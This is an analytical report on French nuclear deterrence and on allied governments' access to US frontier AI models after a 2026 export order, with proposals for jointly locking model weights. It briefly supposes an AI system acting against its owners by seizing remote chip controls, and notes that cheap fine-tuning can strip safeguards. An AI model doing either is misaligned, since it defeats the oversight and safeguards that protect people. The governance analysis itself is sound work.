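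Kennedy asked de Gaulle why an ally should trust France to take a risk that France doubts the United States would take, and that question therefore still needs an answer. Macron's strategic adviser, Xavier Chatel, gave much the same reply as de Gaulle, which was that France shares a continent with its neighbours and has close economic and social ties with them. This is a reason to think that France would care more than the United States about an attack on Germany or Belgium, but it is less convincing for Finland or Greece. Nicole Grajewski, who studies Russian nuclear policy at Sciences Po in Paris, thought it unclear whether Moscow believed that France would risk Paris for Warsaw, but said the Russians were paying attention.

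French officers want an enemy to stay unsure of France's capabilities and intentions until the last moment, according to Defence24's *France embraces adaptive deterrence. Poland joins forward nuclear deterrence programme*. But this vagueness also leaves Poland unsure. If reassuring an ally takes far more credibility than deterring an enemy, as Denis Healey's remark about five and ninety-five per cent implied, the French offer may do more to worry Russia than to reassure France's partners.

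American officials have not tried to stop the partners from joining. Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official, called a larger European contribution to NATO's nuclear deterrence appropriate and reasonable, though he doubted that France could provide an umbrella, because its weapons existed to defend France. Höller (2026) interpreted his comments as tacit approval in *France, Germany create panel to advance shared nuclear deterrence plans*. A partner can therefore talk to Paris about joining without having to choose between France and the United States.

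It also means that the partners have gained little protection against the outcome they fear most, the collapse of the American guarantee. Névine Schepers argues in the Center for Security Studies' *Europe's Changing Nuclear Landscape* (2026) that forward deterrence offers no concrete alternative if that happens. The partners seem to know this. The Danish joint statement, Statsministeriet's *Fælleserklæring om dansk-fransk samarbejde om nuklear afskrækkelse*, still describes European security as relying on American extended deterrence as well as on French and British forces. Xinhua's *France, Netherlands agree on bilateral cooperation framework for nuclear deterrence* (2026) reports almost the same wording in the Dutch statement.

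Germany could probably never have obtained a key to French nuclear weapons. Before the speech, Macron's opponents in France had accused him of planning to share the nuclear "button" with Germany or the European Union, and some called for his removal. Afterwards the conservative leader Bruno Retailleau said he was reassured on the essentials, and Marine Le Pen's far-right National Rally accepted the main principles but criticised the plan as unclear. An offer that gave Germany a veto or assured access would have lost that support.

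France votes for a new president on 18 April and 2 May 2027, and Macron cannot stand again. Le Pen was leading the polls in autumn 2026. Bruno Tertrais, a French specialist in nuclear policy, thought that a president from her party would make the French force less credible to Russia and to the allies. A senior defence official in a partner country expected both sides to re-examine the partnership if Le Pen won. The next president will inherit sole authority over the weapons and could let the exercises and steering groups lapse. The partners have neither custody of French weapons nor a right to decide on their use, so they could do little except turn back to the United States or, in Britain's case, rely on its own submarines.

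## Access to frontier AI models and proposals for joint control, 2023–2026

France's partners had no say in a French launch, but they kept control over their own territory. Governments that used the strongest AI models in late 2026 usually had less control than that, because the models ran on American companies' computers and either the company or the US government could end the service. In June 2026 the US government ended its allies' service without warning. Researchers had already proposed several ways to share control, some modelled on nuclear arrangements, but nobody is known to have applied one to a leading model.

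### Who holds the weights

American companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, hold the weights of the strongest models on servers they own or rent. Foreign governments and firms that use these models over a network have no custody of the weights, and their only veto is to stop using the service or block it at home.

A supplier can end access for ordinary commercial reasons. On 28 August 2026 OpenAI announced, in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, that it intended to stop supplying its models to Cursor, which makes a popular programming tool. SpaceX has its own AI models. OpenAI proposed 12 November as the final day, which gave Cursor 76 days to find replacements.

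The US government has also faced a supplier's refusal. Anthropic had put its Claude models into classified government systems but would not allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats the resulting dispute with the Pentagon as one over custody and release authority. It predicts that if armed forces come to depend on such models, the state will demand "assured access and override rights". Washington can regulate the company, buy from it or take it to court at home, so it has more ways to overcome a refusal than a foreign host does.

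A government that downloads a model's published weights can run the model without anyone's permission. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released a model in January 2025 that it claimed rivalled the leading closed models. But the government still needs computers to run the model. Gomes cites research that found public cloud data centres with AI chips in only 30 countries, and an estimate that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance.

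A supplier could also move some of its work abroad. Anthropic was considering Australia, among other countries, as a second location for training its models, according to Head Topics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*. Training there would put model weights in Australia, but Australia would gain control over them only if the agreement provided for it.

### Mythos and the order of 12 June

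In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said could find security flaws in software better than most people. It decided against a general release and gave first access to twelve American technology companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, and 40 other organisations. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* cites a Politico survey of officials at eight European cybersecurity agencies. Only the German agency confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023 to test advanced models, had already tested it.

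Republic World's *G7 Leaders Discuss ‘Trusted Partners’ Access to Cutting-Edge US AI Models* reported that Anthropic later gave access to organisations in more than 15 countries, including power and water companies. In early June it introduced Mythos 5, again for selected users, and Fable 5, a public version with extra safeguards.

On 12 June, the US government issued an export control order requiring Anthropic to suspend both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched them off for everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order gave no details of the security concern, but the government seemed to have learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic thought the method was narrow and exposed only minor flaws that other public models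 could also find. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

An American official confirmed to Bloomberg that the US Department of Commerce had sent the order (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Some early testers, including the American companies Dragos and Cisco, kept access to the older preview version, but the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost access (Constantin, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, 2026).

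The British government reportedly asked for an exemption, and American officials replied that there was "zero chance" (Stan, 2026, *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*). The prime minister's spokesman denied that Britain had made the request (vc.ru, *Премьер-министр Великобритании запросил у США доступ к Claude Mythos и Fable*). Either way, Britain got no exemption. Koopman (2026), in *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*, wrote of growing fears of an AI "kill switch". Buyers of the F-35 had worried about a kill switch that nobody could find, but Anthropic did not need a hidden switch to cut off access, because it controlled the servers.

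The order was aimed at foreigners, but Americans also lost access to the models. This probably helped end the order quickly, because Anthropic and its American customers both wanted the service restored. If Anthropic had been able to separate its users by nationality immediately, the allies would have had less support for ending the order.

### From a ban to a list

On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic that "certain trusted partners" could use Mythos 5 again, according to Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026). The permission covered certain American organisations, according to Euronews' *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 to certain US organisations* (2026). Four days later Lutnick lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had promised to look for security risks in Fable and fix them, according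 to a Financial Times report relayed in *US Govt Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Mythos 5, Fable 5*. But the commerce department kept the power to withdraw access again, according to an Axios report reprinted in Ya Libnan as *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

The White House had also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small number of government-approved partners. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was now deciding which companies could use the newest models, a decision developers had previously made themselves. A White House official denied that the White House approved releases. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports both claims, which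 may both be accurate if the administration was choosing the companies without a formal power to approve a release. The Cairo Review notes that a presidential order in June had rejected a licensing system and only invited developers to give the government 30 days' access before release.

A foreign user therefore had to satisfy both the company and the American government, and could not always tell which had refused. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* reported that even American firms that wanted to join the "trusted partner" programme were confused about it.

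ENISA received Mythos 5 in September, three months after the first selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). By then Anthropic was introducing the next version, Mythos 5.1, only to vetted American organisations. The delay matters because the model finds security flaws, and organisations with earlier access can start repairing their systems sooner.

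The British institute's experience that autumn shows how quickly an ally's access could change. It tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release but did not receive Mythos 5.1, as Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели* reported. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, offered the model first to a limited set of organisations and promised it to paying customers within days, but the public version refused advanced cyber requests.

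Some British officials suspected that Washington was behind Anthropic's decision. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed later that month that the Trump administration had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American authorities had reviewed them. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* cites a Telegraph report that the White House reversed this in October after lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan.

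Britain evidently had influence in Washington but no enforceable right to the models. It regained access only for safety tests. A government learns from testing what a model can do and may be able to influence the safeguards, but access for testing does not allow its hospitals or armed forces to use the model.

### How allied governments responded

The European Commission said after the June order that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners". Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, called the shutdown a further reason for Europe to strengthen its technological sovereignty. But the Commission kept negotiating for access to Mythos, and Regnier said it already had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. A second supplier is useful when one company refuses access, though both companies are subject to the same government's orders.

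At the G7 summit in mid-June, leaders and officials discussed with Lutnick whether "trusted partners", which might be countries or companies, could have wider access. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, wanted Washington to include partners when it set its controls, so that everyone applied similar standards "rather than having something that gets imposed". Minval Politika, citing the Financial Times, reported that Britain's Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of what losing access to the newest models would mean. Narayan planned to argue in October that Britain needed to develop more technology itself if it wanted a greater say.

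European researchers quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* agreed that the order was a warning but disagreed about how Europe should respond. Konrad Rieck of the Technical University of Berlin wanted Europe to develop and run capable models of its own, and Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich called for joint investment on the scale of Airbus. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute did not believe that Europe could build a competitor to Mythos. He wanted Europe to secure access through contracts tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats.

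The objection to building is practical. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen said that Mistral, the French developer, had fallen far behind in two years and that Europe lacked the large data centres and electricity it would need. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen added that Europe should not count on companies to keep publishing their weights. But a contract with Anthropic would not have helped in June, because Anthropic had to obey its own government whatever it had promised its customers. Röttger's plan therefore depends on his trade threats, which a government would have to be willing to carry out.

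In November 2026 the United States and nine partners, including Britain, Japan, Australia and the United Arab Emirates, signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. All are members of Pax Silica, an American-led group founded in December 2025 partly to reduce "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on suppliers that could exploit it to apply pressure. The signatories promised to work together against theft and smuggling and to protect infrastructure, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). VOA reported no promise that partners would have access to American models, although they were helping to secure the supply of chips and materials the models depend on.

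Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, said the United States should not have withheld Mythos from the Five Eyes, its intelligence partnership with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. She wanted closer cooperation and, according to Head Topics, thought Australia should have priority. Her approach might give some allies better treatment, but a later administration could take it away.

### Proposals that borrow from nuclear control

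*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) contains an early proposal for joint control. Training a leading model requires thousands of specialised chips, which are easier to find and count than software. The paper suggests modifying these chips so that a very large training run could begin only after several parties, such as regulators, independent auditors or an international body, had approved it with digital signatures. It calls this a "start switch" and presents it as speculative, perhaps justified only in extreme circumstances.

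Permissive action links (PALs) have been cited as a precedent for joint control of AI models, and described as systems that require several authorised people to unlock a nuclear weapon. But a PAL gave the host country no say in using the weapon, because the Americans held the codes. The dual key on the Thor missiles is therefore the closer precedent.

Sastry and colleagues recognise that requiring several approvals makes it harder for one party to act recklessly but carries a political danger, because each party with a veto can also block useful work. Those who vote must know enough about a training run to judge it, but the details may be commercial secrets. The paper suggests that cryptographic proofs might one day confirm particular facts about a run without revealing the rest.

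A host whose signature was required could stop a dangerous model from being trained, but the signature would not let it use a model that someone else had trained. The paper extends the idea to risky uses of large amounts of computing power after training, where a signature would also give the host only a veto.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, goes further and proposes joint production. He sets out four institutions:

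- national rules for the largest training runs
- an international agency to monitor those rules, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes
- an agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, that would deny advanced chips to countries without approved rules
- a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies to carry out the largest training runs at highly secure sites

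Belfield argues that only the richest companies and states will be able to afford the largest AI training runs. He describes a possible run in 2030 that would need five gigawatts of electricity, about as much as the largest nuclear power plants produce, and cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. He also thinks chips are easier to control than nuclear goods, because many steps in chip production involve only one to three companies, while each item that nuclear suppliers control has six to 59 manufacturers. He accepts that his case would be much weaker if AI progress came to depend less on enormous computing power.

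An ally in the partnership could expect access to chips and a share of the benefits. Whether it could use the finished model against American wishes would depend on where the partners kept the weights and whose consent they needed to run them. The allies argued over the same question for the proposed multilateral fleet and never settled it. The chip agreement would also let the suppliers cut off a country's imports by withdrawing its approval.

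Gomes takes the host's perspective, writing mainly about countries outside the small group that can train leading models. He argues that refusing them access pushes users towards smuggled chips, unmonitored tools and other suppliers. He would let weights circulate widely and put the controls in the hardware that runs them. Chips would record or report their activity and limit unverified work. He cites designs including FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), in which a secure component would make an AI chip follow agreed rules.

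| Proposal | What the host would get | Veto | Assured access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start switch (Sastry and colleagues) | a vote on large training runs | yes, if its signature is required | no |
| Allied partnership (Belfield) | a part in a joint project, and chips | depends on the terms | only if partners can run the model without American consent |
| Governed open weights (Gomes) | its own copy of the weights | over use on its own computers | yes, as long as its hardware goes on accepting the work |

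Gomes's plan offers the host the most because it starts with weights that the developer has already published. This also makes it the hardest to apply to a model like Mythos, which its developer has refused to publish. The plan also leaves a gap, because people can already run smaller open models on ordinary computers that lack these controls. Gomes cites a finding that training a model on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents, could undo its safeguards.

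### How a lock on weights would work

A supplier that wanted to place a closed model in a host country without giving it away could combine several of these ideas. The lock would work roughly as follows:

1. The supplier encrypts the file of weights and sends it to a data centre in the host country. Without the decryption key the file is useless.
2. The host starts a computer whose processors have a protected area that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read.
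3. The processor produces a signed report of what hardware it is and what software it has loaded. This is called attestation, and the chip maker's signature shows that the report is genuine.
4. The holders of the key check the report. If it matches what they agreed, each sends its share of the key to the protected area.
5. The computer combines the shares there, decrypts the weights and runs the model. Users see the answers but never the weights or the key.
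6. The permission expires after a fixed period. Unless the holders renew it, the computer erases the key and the model stops.

The supplier can construct the shares so that one alone reveals nothing about the key. Suppose the key is 40 and any two of three parties should be able to recover it. The supplier picks a secret random number, say 7, and calculates *40 + 7x* for *x* = 1, 2 and 3. The parties receive 47, 54 and 61. Any two of these numbers determine a straight line, whose value at *x* = 0 is the key. The first two parties, for example, calculate 2 × 47 − 54 = 40. A party that has only 47 cannot work out the key, because a different key and a different random number could also have produced 47. Real systems use enormous numbers and a form of arithmetic that leaves every possible key equally likely to a party with one share.

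The supplier could keep its veto under a two-of-three rule by first splitting the key into two halves, both of which are required. It would then keep one half and divide the other among the hosts.

#### The length of the licence

The renewable permission in step 6 resembles an on-chip licence that Sastry and colleagues describe. A regulator would renew the licence periodically, the chip maker could administer it, and a chip with an expired licence would stop or slow down. The supplier could cut off the host by declining to renew the permission, without having to send a command.

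If a licence lasts *L* days and the supplier renews it every *r* days, a host that loses the supplier's consent has at least *L* − *r* days left. A 90-day licence renewed every 30 days would leave at least 60 days, a little less than OpenAI offered Cursor and far more than anyone had on 12 June. But the supplier would have to tolerate misuse for at least that long. It could add a command that ends a licence early, but a host that expected the command might disconnect the computer from the network first. The parties would also need a clock that the host could not turn back, or a licence that counted calculations instead of days.

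A host under such a lock would still lack assured access, but it would be somewhat better off than a customer using Anthropic's servers, because its confidential data could stay at home and it would have some warning before the model stopped. The chip maker would also gain power, because if it refused to vouch for the host's processors, the other parties' computers would reject them even if every government had agreed to unlock the model.

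### What exists and what is only proposed

Most of the separate parts were available by 2026, but the complete lock was not.

| Part | Position in 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Encrypted storage of weights | ordinary technology |
| Protected processor areas and attestation | on sale, including in some AI chips |
| Release of a key only to an attested computer | on sale as a cloud service |
| Keys or signatures divided among several parties | long established and in commercial use |
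| A renewable licence inside an AI chip | proposed, though cloud companies enforce similar rules in software |
| AI chips that start a large job only with several governments' signatures | proposed |
| All of this protecting a leading model that several governments share | proposed, with no known public demonstration |

Processors already on sale let a customer run confidential work on someone else's computer, usually one owned by a cloud company with a reputation to protect. A government that wanted to extract a model's weights would own the building housing the machines, could take them apart and might spend years on the task. Researchers have repeatedly obtained secrets from protected processors once they had physical access, so a supplier would have reason to doubt that today's products could withstand a determined state.

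Sastry and colleagues also worry that criminals, or an AI system acting against its owners' wishes, might take over remote controls on chips and shut down computers on which people's safety depends. A host would therefore have to trust the supplier's security as well as its intentions. Gomes lists older hardware as another problem, because chips already in use lack the new controls and would run a stolen, decrypted model.

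## What carries over from warheads to model weights

A lock on model weights would leave a host in roughly the position Britain had with the Thor missiles, able to prevent their use but not to ensure it. Beyond that, the nuclear precedents apply only as far as weights resemble warheads, and the two differ in several ways.

| | Warhead | Model weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number | one object, which its owner can count and take back | a file, which a thief can copy without removing the original |
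| Use | once | continuously, often by thousands of people |
| Ageing | an old bomb can still destroy a city | newer models make an old one less useful |
| Host's fear | unwanted use, refusal or both | mainly refusal |
| What the host must add | crews, and an aircraft or missile | computing power, electricity and staff |
| If the lock fails | one weapon is usable | every copy made from then on is usable |

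The biggest weakness in the nuclear precedent is that model weights can be copied. When the American custodians reportedly took the bombs off Greek and Turkish aircraft in 1974, they could be sure that neither country had any left. A supplier that gets its weights file back does not learn how many copies remain. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that whoever obtains a model's weights could strip out its safeguards and redistribute it at scale.

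Model weights are also harder to lock than warheads. A permissive action link has to hold only until the crew uses the bomb, since nothing is left to protect after that. A lock on weights has to hold while the model is running, when the processor must decrypt the weights to use them, and for as long afterward as anyone might want to steal them. A host that extracted the weights once would have that model permanently, and the supplier could no longer veto its use.

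One way to stop a participant from taking the model is never to give anyone all of its weights. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a model split into stages, with each participant running only some of them and passing the results on. The weights in all the stages keep changing in step, so current stages work together, but a piece saved last week does not fit a piece saved today. The proposed multilateral fleet was to have mixed crews for a similar reason, to stop one country from taking a ship. A participant might still learn enough by taking part to build a model that performs as well. And if only one participant could run a particular stage, it could stop the model for everyone.

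Because models are in continuous use, consent covers much more than it does for a bomb. A president who releases a bomb approves one mission, whereas a supplier that renews a model's key approves a month of work, most of which it will never see. Unless software checks individual requests, the supplier can only allow everything or stop everything. A refusal also hurts the host sooner. In peacetime, a nuclear host lost nothing by not having the code. But *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that when the American export order led Anthropic to switch off its newest models in June 2026, businesses that had built them into their work had to stop mid-task.

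A supplier might accept terms for an old model that it would refuse for a new one, because it has less to lose from the old one. Woodward and Rogoyski report that better training methods alone halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, the same performance would take an eighth of the computing power after two years and one sixty-fourth after four. The old model would also be less useful to the host, because attackers may have something better by then.

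The difference in what hosts fear matters most for the dual key, which lets a host block use but does not guarantee access. Italy wanted to be able to block a launch from its soil, while de Gaulle feared that the Americans would not fire at all. Governments that use AI models are mostly in de Gaulle's position, because they need assured access more than a veto. Hatz, Wan and Andersson Lipcsey (2026) describe how Anthropic opened its restricted cybersecurity programme to European organisations, including NATO, on 2 June. Those organisations lost access the same month. A host may also worry about what the supplier does with a model, but a key to the copy in the host's own data centre would not affect the copies the supplier runs at home. Canada's veto had the same limit, because it covered only Canada's own Genies.

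Even with equal access to a shared model, states would not benefit equally. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers rival states sharing models under hardware controls that keep anyone from extracting the weights or removing the safeguards. A state with more computing power could still use the same model more widely and gain more from it, while a small host could be limited by a shortage of chips even if it held every key it wanted.

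### Two consents in numbers

Suppose a supplier and a host each agree to a legitimate use with a chance of 0.9, and each would misuse the model with a chance of 0.01. If their decisions are independent, the results are:

| | Both keys needed | Either key enough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legitimate use goes ahead | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99 |
| Misuse goes ahead | 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 | 1 − 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.0199 |

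Requiring both keys makes misuse about 200 times less likely, but it blocks nearly one legitimate use in five. If occasions for misuse and legitimate use were equally common, it would lose 18 legitimate uses in every 100 and prevent about two misuses. It would be the better rule only if a misuse did more than about nine times as much harm as a blocked use. A nuclear weapon easily meets that condition. A model that helps to run a hospital meets it less easily, and a model that finds security flaws is somewhere in between. Belfield sees both dangers in his proposed partnership of the United States and its allies, where joint decisions could end in gridlock or with the United States outvoted.

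These figures are for one decision, but a model needs consent repeatedly. If the supplier is 90 per cent likely to renew the key each month, the host has only a 28 per cent chance of a year without interruption (0.9¹² = 0.28). To raise that chance to 90 per cent, the supplier would have to be more than 99 per cent likely to renew each month.

The calculation also assumes that one party's decision tells us nothing about the other's. That is least likely to be true in a crisis, when the same false warning can mislead both governments and the same enemy can frighten them. If each acts with chance *p*, and ρ measures how closely their decisions go together (0 if they are independent, 1 if they are always the same), then

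*chance that both act = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p).*

If the two governments' decisions are correlated with ρ at 0.5, the chance of joint misuse rises about fiftyfold, from 0.0001 to about 0.005, while the chance of joint consent to a legitimate use rises only from 0.81 to about 0.86. A second key therefore protects well against one reckless official but much less well against a panic that both governments share.

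Suppliers can also refuse at the same time. A host with two American suppliers, each willing nine times out of ten, may think it has a 0.99 chance that at least one will serve it. If both refuse on the same occasions because the same government tells them to, the chance is only 0.9. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a similar case in June, when customers who reached Anthropic's models through different cloud companies all lost access at once because the legal duty fell on the maker of the models. They advise organisations to use suppliers in different producing countries and to keep a model with published weights in reserve.

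A supplier's average can also mislead a host about the one case that matters. Suppose the supplier grants all ninety requests that the host makes in quiet times and refuses all ten made during a quarrel between the two governments. Its average is 0.9, but a host that needs the model during a quarrel has no chance of getting it. De Gaulle had this kind of doubt about the American promise.

### A draft agreement, clause by clause

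The following agreement is hypothetical, and its figures are illustrative. It covers one model, placed in the host country under a lock with a renewable key. Both the supplier and its government sign it, because the June order would have overridden a contract with Anthropic alone. If the legislature in the supplier's country also approved the agreement, it would be harder for an official to override it with a letter.

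> *Location.* The supplier shall place an encrypted copy of the weights in each of two data centres in the host country. The host shall guard the buildings. Neither party shall move a copy without the other's agreement.

At Incirlik in 2016, the American custodians held the bombs but depended on Turkey for outside electricity and could not have flown the bombs out without Turkey's consent or a fight. This clause would deliberately put the supplier in a similar position. The host could stop anyone from removing the file but could not use it without the supplier's key.

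The supplier would take on a larger risk than it did at Incirlik, because the host could work on the machines in private. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) would keep each group of machines that can read the weights inside a single building, with no direct network link to any other group. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) favours keeping weights at a few sites, but every host that received a copy would add to that number. The paper also warns that security good enough to stop the most capable states could take many years to develop.

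> *Unlocking.* The model shall run only while both parties' keys are valid. The supplier shall renew its key every thirty days, unless it states in writing that someone has stolen the weights, tampered with the lock or used the model for a purpose the parties have excluded.

This is the Thor arrangement, except that the supplier would have to give a reason for stopping the model, whereas an American officer could prevent a Thor launch by doing nothing. Requiring a reason might protect the host against neglect or quiet political pressure. However, the model would still stop if the supplier broke the agreement and let its key lapse, so the host would have a veto and a legal complaint but no assured access.

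*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a central or multilateral body that would issue the keys. Such a body might be less likely than a single government to withhold them for its own reasons. But according to the paper, locking weights would mainly delay or control their release, and would not prevent misuse inside the organisation that trained the model.

> *Consultation.* Before restricting the model, the supplier's government shall show the host its evidence and hear the host's reply. It may restrict the model before consulting the host only if someone is stealing the weights or using them in an attack, and it shall then consult the host within 48 hours.

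NATO's Athens guidelines of 1962 promised consultation only "if time permits". Disputes over AI models will usually leave more time than a missile attack, so the parties could define this exception more narrowly. Consultation would give the host information and a chance to argue, but the supplier's government could still do what it had already planned. Woodward and Rogoyski also want governments such as the US government to publish their criteria for restricting a model, which the host could then cite in its arguments.

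> *Withdrawal.* Either party may end the agreement on twelve months' written notice. If the supplier gives notice, it shall hand over the keys for those twelve months, each valid only for its own month.

Kennedy promised Moscow that the Jupiters would leave Turkey almost seven weeks before his defence secretary raised their removal with the Turkish government. A notice period would have given Turkey more time to bargain and find a replacement, but Turkey would still have had no part in the decision and would not have learned the real reason for it. In June 2026 the time alone would have been valuable, because the American order took effect before any government could buy a substitute.

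The second sentence is essential because without it the supplier could give a year's notice and switch the model off the same day. It is also the part a supplier would like least, because a supplier that no longer trusted the host and wanted to leave would have to let it run the model for another year or prove one of the grounds for refusing to renew.

> *Newer models.* When the supplier offers a more capable model to any customer outside its own government, it shall offer that model to the host within thirty days and on the same terms. The host may keep using the old model.

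After the United States cancelled Skybolt in 1962, Britain obtained Polaris as a replacement, but only on new conditions. An agreement to share model weights could include a clause requiring the supplier to offer the host a newer model within thirty days of supplying it to the first outside customer, on the same terms. But no clause can oblige a supplier to make a successor, and a model built only for the supplier's own government would fall outside the agreement.

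"The same terms" might also be demanding. Woodward and Rogoyski expect producing states to use access as a diplomatic tool. They cite the United Arab Emirates, which accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in return for closer ties.

> Each party may inspect the locked machines with one day's notice, using instruments that both parties have examined. Inspectors shall not read the weights or the host's data.

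In April 1962 American inspectors could enter the alert area at a German air base only because German headquarters had given permission the day before. They could see how weak American custody was, but they could not fix it. Under this clause the supplier could likewise learn the state of the lock, but the lock would be no stronger. The clause would also let the host look for hidden commands, which most buyers of the F-35 cannot do. *AI Security Priorities* suggests that hardware custody of this kind could let states verify one another's commitments on how they deploy a model and who may use it.

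In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) reports that the strongest nuclear inspection systems had no known major failures. An earlier system for checking civilian nuclear programmes concentrated on sites governments had declared and repeatedly missed secret ones. An inspector of locked machines would have the same problem, since an intact copy of the model weights in the data centre does not prove that there is no other copy elsewhere.

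Baker is nevertheless fairly optimistic. He thinks that with enough preparation, checking AI chips would be no harder than the problems that arms control overcame. Engineers would need affordable ways to check a chip without revealing the user's secrets, and governments would need to start with a limited system that they could expand later, as they did with nuclear inspections. But he is writing about training runs on thousands of specialised chips, which are much easier to find than a copied file of model weights.

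> *Fallback.* If the supplier stops renewing its key for any reason not listed in the unlocking clause, the host may unlock the previous model with its own key alone, for use in hospitals, power supply and cyber defence. The host may also keep models from other suppliers.

This clause resembles the "supreme national interests" exception for Britain's Polaris missiles, because the host would judge for itself when it applied. The supplier would probably resist it more than any other clause, because only this one guarantees the host access at any time, even against the supplier's wishes. For the clause to work, the host would need to hold, from the start, everything required to unlock the previous model. The host could then cheat, so the supplier would in effect have given that model away. The supplier might agree to this for a model that was a year or two old.

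Britain could act on its exception because it had its own crews and warheads. A host would similarly need its own computers and people who could run the model without help, even if the weights were published. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, recommends at least 64 AI chips to run it, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. They advise governments to store such weights at home because the United States was reportedly considering limits on access to Chinese open models, and a host that waited might be unable to download them.

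A comparison from July 2026 gives some idea of what a host would lose by falling back on such a model. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3 on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed American models succeeded six or seven times. Kimi K3 also failed to run arbitrary code using any of 41 recent flaws in browser software, while the best closed models did so with about twenty. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would not have had that much capability either. Woodward and Rogoyski think that much routine defence, such as sorting security logs and deciding what to repair first, does not need the best model.

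A host might sign all seven clauses and still build its own model. Europe built the Galileo satellite navigation system even though its ally, the United States, already offered GPS, because the United States could deny the service in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski expect allies to build their own AI models too, since allies never find assurances of access fully credible. A capable fallback would at least make the decision to build one less urgent.

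### Sharing the lock with a rival

A supplier might also want its rivals to have good locks. The United States cooperated with the Soviet Union on permissive action links during the Cold War because safer Soviet weapons made Americans safer too, according to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025). The same reasoning could apply to model weights, because a thief who stole a dangerous model from a Chinese company could use it against anyone.

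Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, studied when states manage to share nuclear safety technology. He compared cases in which the United States cooperated with the Soviet Union, and later Russia, and with China, including some in which cooperation failed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) summarises his 2024 study as finding that the outcome depended on how complex the technology was and how much the two sides trusted each other. More complex devices required much more trust because the two sides had to cooperate closely on technical details, and each risked exposing sensitive information. Ding applies this finding to proposals to build "Permissive Action Links for AI".

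If he is right, some parts of a lock on weights would be much easier to share than others. Anyone can look up the mathematics of splitting a key. The hard part is building a processor whose secrets stay hidden from an owner who can take it apart. American engineers who helped a rival build one might have to explain how their own processors can fail, and they could also teach the rival a good deal about advanced chips. RAND thinks it may be safer to discuss risk management or incident reporting with China than to cooperate on technology. This would protect American secrets but would not give China a better lock. It might still build the contacts between experts that, in the case of PALs, made later cooperation possible.

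Ding's finding is also relevant to allies. A supplier that trusts a host less will be less willing to explain how the lock works, and a host that does not understand the lock has less reason to believe it contains no hidden command.

### The case against the nuclear comparison

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), the American security researchers Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue that nuclear history is the wrong guide. They point out that AI is a general-purpose technology with mostly commercial uses, and "not a weapon at all". They would rather learn from bodies that set standards for widely used technologies, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

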